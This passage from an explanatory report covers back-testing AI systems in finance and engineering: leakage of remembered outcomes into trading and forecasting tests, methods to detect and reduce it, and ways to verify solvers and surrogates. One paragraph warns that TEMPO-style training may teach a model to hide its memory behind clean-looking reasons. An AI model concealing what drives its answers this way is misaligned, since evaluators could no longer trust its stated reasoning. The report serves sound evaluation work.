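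Costs matter most for strategies that trade often. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of each day's headlines and found that the ratings weakly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-rated stocks changed each day, so a cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain, and the benchmark's basic charge is 5 basis points. Xu and colleagues cite a re-run of another AI trader, TradingAgents, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. Large orders can cost more because they move the price.

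### Gaps in published studies

Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of language models in trading, published between 2022 and 2026, for evidence on six threats to the validity of reported returns. They judged only what each study reported. The table leaves out studies to which a question did not apply.

| Threat | Studies assessed | Fully reported | Partly reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
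| Information reached the strategy too early | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| The model remembered the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Later information influenced the choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| The study left out trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| The researchers picked the best setting or run | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| The test covered only one kind of market | 14 | 4 or 6 | 8 or 6 | 2 |

The last row has two sets of figures because the paper's text and table disagree. None of the studies applied the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting or any other correction for multiple trials. FinMem, for example, chose the risk setting with the highest return during the test period. It also ran repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice. In eight of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates, every continuous test was shorter than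 a year.

Xu and colleagues selected the 18 studies to compare different designs, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. A result with missing information may still be correct, but a reader cannot rule out these explanations for the profit.

### Why back-tests are still useful

Live trading prevents an agent from seeing news early, but each day happens only once. Wang gives the example of LiveTradeBench, a 50-day live test that nobody can repeat with a newer model. A live comparison of two agents is fair only if they traded on the same days, and a live test that began in 2026 can't show how an agent would have handled the crash of 2020.

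Live trading is also a slow test, because distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero takes 16 years of results, whether live or back-tested. A back-test can cover several markets in days, and the tester can change one thing at a time, as Wang did by removing the headlines. Back-tests are good at exposing strategies that only work with early news, free trades or a favourable list of stocks, but they are much worse at proving skill, because every repetition uses the same history.

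### What to ask for

Anyone judging a profitable back-test should ask the developer for:

- a dated log of every configuration and run, including the discarded ones, with a deflated Sharpe ratio or probability of backtest overfitting calculated from it
- the returns of several complete runs of the final version, not just the best one
- the rule for choosing securities, the date of the information it used, and the treatment of companies that later failed
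- the time at which each piece of news became available, and evidence that every trade used a later price
- returns after costs, and the level of costs at which the profit disappears
- alpha with its standard error, the average share of money in stocks, and the returns of an index fund and a simple trend rule over the same days
- separate results for rising and falling markets, and for dates before and after the model's training cutoff

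## Language models that remember the test period

Even if a tester dates every price and headline correctly, a language model may have learned the answer in training. For example, a tester might give a model with a training cutoff of January 2025 only documents from February 2023 or earlier, set the as-of date to 1 March 2023, and ask whether Silicon Valley Bank will still be open at the end of March. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, and journalists, analysts and officials wrote about the failure over the next two years. Much of that text is probably in the model's training data. If the model gives the bank a 10% chance of survival, the tester can't tell whether the forecast came from sound analysis of the balance sheet or from later text about the failure.

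Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that temporal leakage can occur even if the test question never appears in the training data. The same event produces the outcome used for scoring and the articles that the model learns from. Searching the training data for copies of the test questions therefore misses this leakage. Wang's method of catching early headlines also misses it because it checks only the inputs.

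The risk depends on how much people have written about the outcome. Share prices, the profits of listed companies and large bankruptcies are widely reported online, while a private client's fuel bills rarely are. The risk is therefore low when back-testing invoice coding on unpublished ledgers and high when back-testing loss forecasts for well-known borrowers.

Models can remember financial history in detail. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The models averaged 85% on questions about share prices on particular days, where an answer within 1% earned full marks and one within 3% earned half. They averaged 90% on questions about how a share had moved over several weeks. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) report in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that tests with the benchmark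 Look-Ahead-Bench also showed that models can recite S&P 500 prices from their training period exactly. In a recall probe in Wang's rta-bench-1, the rank correlation between recalled and actual results was 0.69 before the cutoff and 0.25 after it.

### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

A model that can recite a price when asked may not use it when trading. *Profit Mirage* tested this by comparing how five published trading agents performed before and after their model's training cutoff. All five used GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023, to trade NASDAQ-100 shares. Their total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the middle two quarters of 2021, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. The profits fell by half or more but did not disappear, although the paper describes them as evaporating.

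Memory is one explanation for the fall, and a change in the market is another. The market returned 13.79% in one period and 13.35% in the other, which is the paper's evidence that the two were comparable, but periods with the same overall return can still differ in how much prices swing and which shares lead. Cash also paid almost nothing in 2021 but about 5% a year in late 2024, which lowers any Sharpe ratio that subtracts the return on cash. Each period lasted only six months, so the standard error of each Sharpe ratio was about 1.4. The five agents aren't five independent tests, because they used the same model in the same two markets. A tester can reduce these doubts by running a simple rule that uses no language model over both periods. If its profits also halve, memory isn't needed to explain the agents' fall.

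In one of the paper's more direct tests of memory, the researchers altered the agents' inputs for ten large companies, for example by removing important news or replacing prices with random ones. The agents' predictions stayed the same in 69% to 82% of cases. This suggests that the inputs had little effect on the predictions, but an agent that nearly always predicts "buy" would produce the same result without remembering anything. Repeating the experiment on dates after the cutoff would help to distinguish memory from a tendency to predict "buy".

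In another experiment, the researchers trained two small models on market data that covered the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while the models' accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. This is the strongest of the results because the researchers knew what they had added to the training data.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not enough

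Zhang and Stadie tested the before-and-after comparison where memory could not affect it. They took yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public archive that also records what human forecasters predicted before each outcome. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, then split these into an earlier and a later half. A model's score was the crowd's squared error minus its own. If the crowd's forecast was 60%, the model's was 70% and the event happened, the score was 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07.

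GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual comparison would have concluded that all four remembered outcomes, although none could have seen those outcomes.

Recency explains the gap. The training data of a model with a December cutoff covers the candidates in a February election and their autumn polling, but for an event the following summer it lacks months of relevant news. Even without any memory of outcomes, the model's forecasts therefore get worse as questions move away from the cutoff, much as they would if it had remembered the earlier outcomes. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, showed no significant gap, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest range of test dates. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that same short range, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less and none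 was significant.

They also prove that adding more questions cannot solve the problem. The error the model would have made using only legitimate information is its honest error. The error recorded before the cutoff is the honest error minus any reduction due to memory, and the back-test measures only that difference. If the recorded squared error averages 0.12, the honest error could be 0.12 with no help from memory, or 0.20 with memory reducing it by 0.08. In principle, it could be anything up to 1. More questions make the 0.12 more precise but don't narrow that range.

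Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that the test is clean either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and the model's memory may have made up the difference.

### How much a partial memory adds

Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for the inflation of the score, which is the amount by which memory lowers the squared error. They assume that memory pulls the forecast some of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

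forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w runs from 0 for no pull to 1 for full recall. The forecast's remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so its squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest squared error. The difference is

inflation = honest squared error × [1 − (1 − w)²] = honest squared error × w(2 − w)

The table applies this to an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happened, which has a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36.

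| w | Forecast | Squared error | Inflation | Share of the gain from full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 100% |

At w = 0.5 the model gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer, yet its 70% forecast looks like ordinary caution. A tester who looks only for suspiciously confident forecasts will miss this.

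Memory adds little when the model's forecast would have been good without it. If the model would have given the correct outcome a 90% probability, full recall lowers its squared error by only 0.01. Ten fully remembered surprises like the one in the table lower the total squared error by 3.6, while 300 fully remembered outcomes of the 90% kind lower it by 3. The share of test questions that a model has seen is therefore a poor measure of how much memory distorts the back-test.

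The formula applies only to squared error and doesn't cover false memories, such as an early news report that later proved wrong. For tasks marked right or wrong, the gain is proportional to w. Suppose a model would solve 40% of programming problems without recall, but reproduces a memorised solution half the time. It then solves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%, a gain of 30 percentage points, which is half the 60-point gain from full recall.

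To check the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted memories in a model. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including invented news articles about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes, so both gained the same background knowledge. The articles for each of the 988 questions appeared 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times, with the number chosen at random.

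The copy that had seen outcomes did no better on questions without articles. A single article lowered its squared error by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula's predictions fell within the 95% interval for seven of the ten groups checked. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where memory influenced the forecasts less. This was one model with light extra training, but Zhang and Stadie found a similar pattern in Hubble, a set of models whose developers had inserted test questions during the original training. In Hubble, 16 copies of a question raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

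### Measuring the inflation in a real back-test

Scores alone can't show whether memory has inflated them, so the tester needs outside information, such as a known training cutoff. Accuracy that comes from forecasting skill should decline gradually as the questions' dates pass the cutoff, whereas memory of outcomes should end there. A sudden rise in error at the cutoff, after adjusting for question difficulty, is therefore evidence of memory. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

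In the planted experiment, Zhang and Stadie compared questions from the 90 days before and after the artificial cutoff. Error rose by 0.052 in the copy that had seen outcomes and by 0.012 in the other, which was not significant. But the planted articles had improved the forecasts by only 0.024 on average. Most of the rest of the jump arose because the first copy had also learned to favour "no" in general, since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". This had almost no effect on its error before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but raised it after the cutoff, where more than a third were "yes". The jump combined the help before the cutoff with the harm after it, so a tester shouldn't use it to correct a score.

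A real jump can also understate the model's memory. People may have written little about the last events before the cutoff by the time the developer collected the training data. Some outcomes, such as a very one-sided election, are effectively settled before the official date, so the model can predict them without remembering the result. The jump measures memory only near the cutoff. To estimate memory for earlier years, the tester has to assume that the trend in honest error extends backwards, and Zhang and Stadie found that this assumption failed on their programming data.

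The other source of outside information is a control model whose cutoff comes before the test period. Suppose the tested model's squared error averages 0.12 on questions before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions after it. On the same questions, the control's error rises from 0.18 to 0.22. The control can't have memorized any of the outcomes, so its rise of 0.04 must come from the questions and their dates. The tested model's error rises by 0.08, which is 0.04 more than the control's, and that difference is the estimated inflation. The tester adds it to the recorded 0.12 to get a corrected error of 0.16. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

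The control can be less accurate overall, but its accuracy without memorized outcomes has to change over time in the same way as the tested model's. A weak model does badly at every date, so using it as the control makes the tested model's ordinary advantage from more recent knowledge look like memory. Zhang and Stadie estimated inflation of 0.055 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when they used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, but found no significant inflation with GPT-5. A mismatch in the other direction can hide real leakage. The tester can look for both problems by comparing the two models on dates after both cutoffs, when neither can have memorized the outcomes. GPT-5 also failed this check, although in a direction that should have made leakage look larger.

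### What the two methods found in released models

The clearest results came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by the contests they appeared in. Zhang and Stadie found that, relative to newer models, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither dropped significantly at any other date they tried. These models are old, but the result shows that the method works outside controlled experiments.

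Among newer models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Zhang and Stadie measured this by comparing its answers with forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 that were submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. The true size of the jump is uncertain, because only 60 of the questions resolved in the 90 days before the cutoff and jumps at dates without a cutoff reached 0.048. Comparing GPT-5.5 with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant. Those two models have January 2026 cutoffs and may have memorized the same outcomes, which would hide some of the leakage.

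Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at each model's own cutoff, and no significant inflation in the five models they compared with GPT-5. This is weak reassurance, because the tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. In the planted experiment, 64 articles per question produced an average gain of 0.063, which several of these tests could have missed.

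### Testing only after the cutoff

Few firms have a well-matched control model and hundreds of questions around the cutoff. The simplest alternative is to use only cases whose outcomes came after the cutoff. Developers' stated cutoffs are approximate, so the tester should leave a margin, such as the 30 days Zhang and Stadie used.

Testing only on cases from after the model's training cutoff leaves a short test period. A firm that tests a model in October has about nine months of cases if the training data ends in January. That may be plenty for testing fraud scores, but it is far too short to judge a trading strategy.

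The model must also have no access to later documents. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured how much of a model's stated reasoning relied on information from after the as-of date. The researchers split each explanation into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and weighted the claim by how much it changed the forecast. The table shows the weighted share of claims that became public after the as-of date. In each cell, the first figure is for questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and the second is for questions that resolved after them.

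| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 5.2% / 0.6% | 2.7% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.2% |
| Web search restricted to earlier pages | 13.1% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 17.0% | 4.7% / 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC (search, then a check of each claim) | 1.8% / 3.7% | 1.0% / 2.7% | 0.8% / 4.2% |

With search, the share was 16.7% to 18.5% even on questions the models could not remember. Websites give unreliable publication dates and edit pages after publication, so later facts get past the date filter. A tester who wants to allow search should save the documents on the as-of date or run a forward test.

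### Instructions and hidden names

Telling the model to ignore everything after the as-of date is easy, but it only partly works. In the table, the share of claims that used later information despite this instruction was five to nine times as high when the models could remember the outcome as when they could not. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that 12.7% of Qwen3.5-35B's claims in a stock-ranking test relied on later information despite a similar instruction, and some of these claims quoted closing prices from after the as-of date. These measurements count only what a model writes, so they miss any memory that changes the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

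Testers can also replace company names and change dates, as Wang did in some runs of rta-bench-1. This makes recall harder, but a model may still identify a famous company from its products or the pattern of its share price. Replacing names also removes information that the model could legitimately use. For example, a prompt that calls Tesla "Company 7" may leave out the fact that it makes cars, which an analyst in 2022 would have known.

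Li, Wang and Ma compared these two defences using 11 small models that traded the index fund SPY. They ranked the models by their Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020, which all of them might remember, and again in 2025, after all their cutoffs. If memory had distorted the first ranking, a good defence should bring it closer to the second. The rank correlation was 0.78 without any defence, but fell to 0.55 when the researchers hid the names and to 0.48 when they strengthened the instruction. This is limited evidence against the two methods, because one year of trading gives a noisy ranking. The researchers also left the dates in place when they hid the names, so a model that remembers the crash of March 2020 could use that memory without knowing which fund it was trading.

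### Checking the date of each claim

TimeSPEC, the method in the last row of the table, works in five steps.

1. The model searches for earlier documents and drafts a forecast with its reasons.
2. A checking program splits the reasons into claims and removes those that became public after the as-of date.
3. If it removed any, the model searches again and writes a new draft.
4. The program checks the new claims in the same way.
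5. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the claims that passed.

TimeSPEC cut the share of later claims by 83% to 89% on questions before the cutoff, compared with date-filtered search alone. The models' accuracy, measured as 1 minus the squared error, fell by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

The method can't stop the model's memory from affecting which facts it chooses. A model that remembers a company's collapse might list its debts and the resignation of its finance director, and leave out its growing sales. Every claim would be true and correctly dated, but the forecast would still depend on the model's memory of the collapse. The language model used in the final step also still has everything it learned in training, although Zhang and colleagues argue that this step excludes unchecked knowledge because its prompt contains only approved claims.

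*TEMPO* describes a way to train a model to follow the as-of date. The model writes several answers to each past question. If any answer contains a later claim, the training rewards answers with fewer such claims. When none does, it rewards accurate forecasts. Across three tasks and two models, later claims fell to between 0.6% and 3.7% of all claims, but TimeSPEC had a lower share in five of the six comparisons.

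This training could teach the model to hide its memory, because it rewards the model for matching past outcomes, which it may remember, as long as its reasons don't appear to rely on memory. In the stock-ranking test, the trained Qwen3-30B model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 with actual returns. The untrained model's average was −0.05 on later questions, whose outcomes it could not remember. The paper treats this difference as evidence of real forecasting ability, but hidden memory would produce it too. Testing the trained model on the later questions would be more informative.

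### Damping the memory as the model answers

FinCAD, the method that Li, Wang and Ma propose, tries to subtract the memory while the model is writing. A language model chooses each word by giving every candidate a score. FinCAD calculates these scores twice. The first set uses the full financial data, and the second uses only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers. It then combines them:

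adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1 with the data, and scores of 3 and 0 from memory alone. With α = 0.5, the adjusted score for "buy" is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and for "sell" it is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the model no longer prefers buying. FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It uses a higher value when the model is more confident than usual about that company, since this may indicate a memory of that date.

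In tests on five large companies over 2010–2020, FinCAD reduced the average return by 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Phi-4-14B. In 2025, after both models' cutoffs, it changed Qwen's average return by less than 2% and left Phi's unchanged. We would expect this pattern if FinCAD mostly removes memory. FinCAD also raised the rank correlation among the 11 models from 0.78 to 0.85, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B.

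FinCAD needs the scores for every candidate word, which most commercial services don't provide. Li, Wang and Ma tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It can also damage reasoning. With a fixed α of 0.9, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 21 percentage points. Nobody knows what return these models would have earned in the back-test without any memory of the test period, so a lower return with FinCAD doesn't show how much of that memory has been removed.

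### Models trained only on text up to a date

Developers can avoid the problem by training a model only on text from before the as-of date. Researchers have built several such models, including Time Machine GPT and DatedGPT. If the dates of the training texts are reliable, the training data can't contain the outcome.

A back-test that covers many years needs a series of these models. One trained on text up to 2010 is safe for testing forecasts of 2015, but its training text would leave out the years in between, so its forecasts would be worse than those of a model trained on text up to 2014. Training a new version for each year solves this but costs much more.

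A good result for a date-limited model is also weak evidence about a different model that the firm plans to use. Zhang and Stadie raise this objection to retraining in general, because retraining can't show how much memory has helped a particular commercial model. A date-limited model could still serve as the control in their second method, provided its accuracy without help from memory changes over time in the same way as the commercial model's. They list a pair of equally capable models with different cutoffs among the next things the field needs.

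## Engineering: exact solutions, measured data and recorded software behaviour

Engineers can often create new test cases instead of relying on old records. They can write an equation whose exact solution they know, run an experiment or a slow simulation on a new design, or give a new input to the program they want to replace. A language model can't have memorised the answer to a newly created case, so training cutoffs matter much less here than in finance. Choosing the cases is harder, because a system can match the reference answers on every case tested and still fail on others.

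### Manufactured solutions

Suppose an AI system has written a solver, a program that computes approximate solutions to a differential equation. Most equations that engineers care about have no known exact solution to compare with the output. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester instead chooses a solution, substitutes it into the equation to find the input that would produce it, runs the program on that input, and compares the output with the chosen solution.

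A simple example is the equation −u″ = f for x between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends. In suitable units, u is the small deflection of a stretched string under a load f, and u″, the second derivative of u, measures how sharply the string curves. If the tester chooses u = sin(πx), then u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the load must be f = π² sin(πx).

The solver divides the string into steps of length h and replaces the second derivative with differences between neighbouring points:

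[−u(x − h) + 2u(x) − u(x + h)] / h² = f(x)

This gives one equation for each point between the ends, and the solver solves them together. For this load, a correct solver returns sin(πx) multiplied by π²h² / (2 − 2cos(πh)). That factor is 1.0083 for h = 0.1 and 1.0021 for h = 0.05, so the largest error, in the middle of the string, is 0.0083 on the coarse grid and 0.0021 on the fine one.

Halving the step h divides the error by four, as theory predicts for a second-order difference formula, whose error shrinks in proportion to h². If the AI-written code shows the same rate, that is good evidence that it applies the formula correctly.

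A small error on a single grid is much weaker evidence. Suppose the AI system rounded a constant, which made the left-hand side of the equation 0.1% too large. The table compares the largest errors of its solver with those of a correct one.

| Step h | Correct solver | Faulty solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.0073 |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.00049 |
| 0.0125 | 0.00013 | 0.00087 |

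On the first three grids the faulty solver looks more accurate than the correct one, because its mistake partly cancels the error from the coarse steps. But its error doesn't fall by a factor of four with each refinement, and on the finest grid it rises again. With still smaller steps, the error would level off at 0.001.

The tester has to choose the solution carefully. Since sin(πx) is zero at both ends, a solver that ignores the end values it receives and always uses zero would pass. Adding 1 + x to the solution would expose this fault. A quadratic such as x(1 − x) is a poor choice because the difference formula is exact for it, which leaves no error to measure. The tester should also work out f independently of the AI system, by hand or with algebra software, because if the AI system dropped the minus sign in both the solver and f, the two mistakes would cancel.

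The method also works for much harder equations. If a metal's conductivity depends on its temperature, the heat equation may be too hard to solve for a given heat source, but the tester can still choose a temperature function and differentiate it.

Manufactured solutions verify the code but do not validate the physics. The load in the example was calculated from the chosen answer, so the test used no measurements of a real string. The same solver would give wrong deflections for a stiff steel beam on any grid, because beam bending follows an equation with a fourth derivative.

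### Surrogate models and conformal intervals

Even a correct solver may need hours for each design, so engineers who want thousands of answers train a surrogate. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) describes a surrogate as an approximation to the function linking a system's inputs to its outputs. The reference results come from experiments or from the slow simulation. If they come from a simulation, a match shows only that the surrogate reproduces that simulation well.

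Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, rebuilt a published surrogate model for microfluidic devices that produce tiny droplets in narrow channels. The model predicts droplet diameter from the channel dimensions and flow rates. Zhang randomly split 868 measurements 15 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, and found an average error of 5.3%. On 64 measurements from other publications, the average error was 11.0%.

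The error bars did worse. Zhang gave each prediction an interval that should contain the measured diameter 90% of the time. They contained it in 91.0% of test cases in the random splits, but in only 55.1% of the cases from other publications. With 64 cases, chance could easily move that last figure by 10 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a 35-point shortfall from 90%.

These were conformal intervals, which are error bars sized from past errors. In the simplest version, a tester takes 99 measured droplets that the surrogate did not train on and sorts its 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 6 micrometres, the tester attaches ±6 micrometres to every new prediction. If a new droplet comes from the same mix of devices and fluids as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being 6 micrometres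 or less. With n past errors, the tester uses the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, so the method needs at least nine past errors.

Zhang used a version whose interval width varies from case to case, but it depends on the same argument. The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate, because a less accurate one gets wider intervals. The new cases must come from the same source as the past ones, however, and another laboratory's droplets, made with different devices, don't meet that condition.

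A random split hides this weakness because measurements from the same device end up in both training and testing. Zhang therefore also held out whole groups, such as all the measurements from one device, laboratory or chemical mixture. The six public datasets contained 107 such groups. Zhang then trained a correction to the original surrogate on a few measurements from the held-out group. With 20 measurements or fewer, the error fell to at most 1.25 times its level in development for 94% of the new chemical mixtures, 90% of the new laboratories and 40% of the new devices. Under a stricter reading of the study's rule on measurement noise, the figure for mixtures drops to 27%.

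Zhang found no statistic that could certify individual predictions without new measurements. The ranking of surrogate types on random splits also did not predict their ranking in the later tests. A firm that compares two surrogates on a random split may therefore choose the wrong one for its own devices.

### How a few new simulations restored the error bars

*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) tested conformal intervals on a milder change. Its surrogates predict how fast a disturbance grows at the edge of the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. They take milliseconds per case, while physics programs take minutes or hours. The main dataset held 38,879 simulated plasmas similar to those of JET, a tokamak in England, with growth rates between 0 and 0.59.

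When Vakhshouri split the plasmas at random, the 90% intervals contained the physics program's answer 89.9% of the time, with a width of ±0.016. Vakhshouri then trained a surrogate on the less triangular plasmas and tested it on the most triangular 30%. Coverage, the share of cases inside the interval, fell to 85.3%. The fall was smaller than Vakhshouri had predicted and much smaller than in Zhang's study, probably because all these plasmas belong to one family of machine.

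Sizing the intervals from simulations of the new shapes restored the coverage. The last column below, calculated from the theory of conformal intervals, gives the coverage that one set of simulations in 20 would fall below by chance.

| Simulations of new shapes | Average coverage | Width of interval | One set in 20 falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | ±0.055 | 74% |
| 30 | 90.3% | ±0.026 | 80% |
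| 100 | 90.4% | ±0.024 | 85% |

Thirty simulations are enough for a fairly narrow interval, but its 90% coverage is an average over many possible sets of 30. In Vakhshouri's experiment, the worst 5% of sets had coverage of about 82% or less, close to the theoretical figure. An engineer draws only one set, so an interval labelled 90% may have only 80% coverage.

The average also hid low coverage for some plasmas. With one interval width for all cases in the random split, coverage was about 95% for stable plasmas but 78.4% for those with growth rates above 0.2. The tester can reduce this problem by sorting cases by predicted growth rate and sizing the interval separately for each range, which raised coverage for the high-growth cases to 88.4%.

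Another approach is to send doubtful cases back to the physics program. Vakhshouri used two alarms, one for disagreement among five copies of the surrogate and one for inputs far from the training data. Together they flagged 22.7% of the new shapes, and coverage on the rest was 92.5%. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it needs repeating on other data. When Vakhshouri tried a later version on plasmas from five real tokamaks, its checks rejected all five. In the plasma from DIII-D, in California, overall figures such as size and current were all within the training range. A simple check of those figures would have accepted it, but the pressure was more concentrated towards the centre than in any typical training case.

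Vakhshouri also reports mistakes in the tests. A conference abstract gave the correlation between the copies' disagreement and the surrogate's error as 0.69, but the correct value was about zero. The script had scored the copies before one of them finished training. Another check compared the surrogate with the wrong simulation because of an indexing error. A tester can catch some mistakes like these by first running the scripts on a case with a known score, such as outputs copied from the references.

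The study did not compare any surrogate with an experiment. Two physics programs with somewhat different assumptions gave growth rates of 0.294 and 0.245 for nearly the same plasma. A conformal interval calibrated against one program does not account for that difference, or for the difference between either program and a real plasma.

### Auditing the design that the surrogate picks

An engineer searching thousands of designs for the best one relies mainly on the surrogate's prediction for the design it ranks first, and that prediction is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true strength of 100, and the surrogate's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will be about 116 on average. The same selection bias makes the best of many trading strategies look better than it is. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace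 the Experiment?*, prove that for errors of this kind, with standard deviation σ, the prediction for the top-ranked of N designs exceeds the true value by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average, or 26 in this example.

Overall accuracy scores can miss the problem. Suppose 10,000 designs have strengths spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a surrogate predicts all of them perfectly except the weakest, which it puts at 101. Its R² (the share of the variation in true strength that its predictions explain) is 0.999, but an engineer who uses it to choose the strongest design will get the weakest.

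Ma and Zhao propose an audit that imitates the real search:

1. Draw a pool of candidate designs in the same way as the real search will.
2. Let the surrogate choose the best one.
3. Run the experiment or full simulation on that design only, and record whether it falls short.
4. Repeat with new pools.

If the chosen design never falls short in 300 rounds, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same rule as for 300 correct invoices. An audit of randomly chosen designs would need far more evaluations to support the same claim, because most of the evaluations would test designs that the search would never pick.

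To check this, Ma and Zhao used searches for good settings or structures for machine-learning models, where they knew the true result of every option. In one search, they trained two surrogates with the same method. In the conventional test, which uses random options, the two performed almost identically, overestimating the result by more than the tolerance 24.7% and 25.2% of the time. But when each surrogate chose from pools of 1,000 options, one overestimated its own choice 0% of the time and the other 100%.

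A conformal interval does not solve this either. Ma and Zhao used 120 true evaluations to set a floor that the true result should fall below only 20% of the time. The floor held for random options, but in the worst setting 99% of the surrogate's choices fell below it. When they set floors by auditing the surrogate's own choices, also with 120 evaluations, the true result fell below the floor at most 15% of the time.

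The audit applies to one trained surrogate and one way of generating candidates, so the engineer has to repeat it after retraining the surrogate or changing the search. Ma and Zhao repeated theirs after switching the search to different image-recognition tasks, and all 24 new floors held. For a project that needs 100 designs of top-1% quality, the surrogate took 14 times fewer true evaluations than testing random designs, even counting its training and audit. A skilled search without a surrogate would narrow that gap. Their examples all come from machine learning, so the reduction could be quite different for bridges or chemicals.

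The engineer must also keep the surrogate's predictions out of the reference results. Some design programs save computing time by storing predictions in the same table as measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which a search that does this always selects the wrong design as best, without running any real evaluation, because the surrogate's predictions confirm one another.

### Tests that need no known answer

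A tester can also check a surrogate without a reference result by using a metamorphic test, which changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, if water flows through a symmetrical channel and the tester flips the channel upside down, the predicted flow should flip too.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, ran this test on a surrogate that predicts the flow past a cylinder, step by step, at the points of a mesh. The surrogate was accurate on ordinary test cases, with a median one-step error of 2.2%. But when they mirrored the input, its prediction differed from the mirror image of the original prediction by a median of 74%.

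Part of that difference came from the test itself, because the cylinder was slightly off-centre and the mesh was uneven, so many mirrored points had no exact partner. But the difference was about four times the error that Li and colleagues estimated this mismatch would cause. They then built perfectly symmetrical meshes without a cylinder, where the flipped prediction should have matched exactly. Six trained versions of the surrogate failed on all three inputs, and in the first such test the difference was slightly larger than the flow itself. The result shows that the surrogate had not learned the symmetry, which matters to an engineer who wants to use it on new channel shapes. It doesn't show that ordinary predictions are bad, because these meshes did not resemble the training data.

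A metamorphic test needs a relation that holds and a measurement precise enough to check it. Water neither appears nor disappears inside a channel, so the flow into any small region should equal the flow out. Li and colleagues could not test this directly, because even the reference simulation appeared to break the rule when measured on their coarse mesh. They could check only that the surrogate broke it by the same amount, to within 1%. Air around a fast aircraft wing compresses, so the volume flowing into a region need not equal the volume flowing out, and a surrogate that failed this test could still be right.

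The same caution applies to accounts. Changing the order in which a system reads a month's invoices should not change the closing balances. Doubling every amount should double the profit before tax, unless a doubled purchase crosses the threshold above which the company treats it as an asset.

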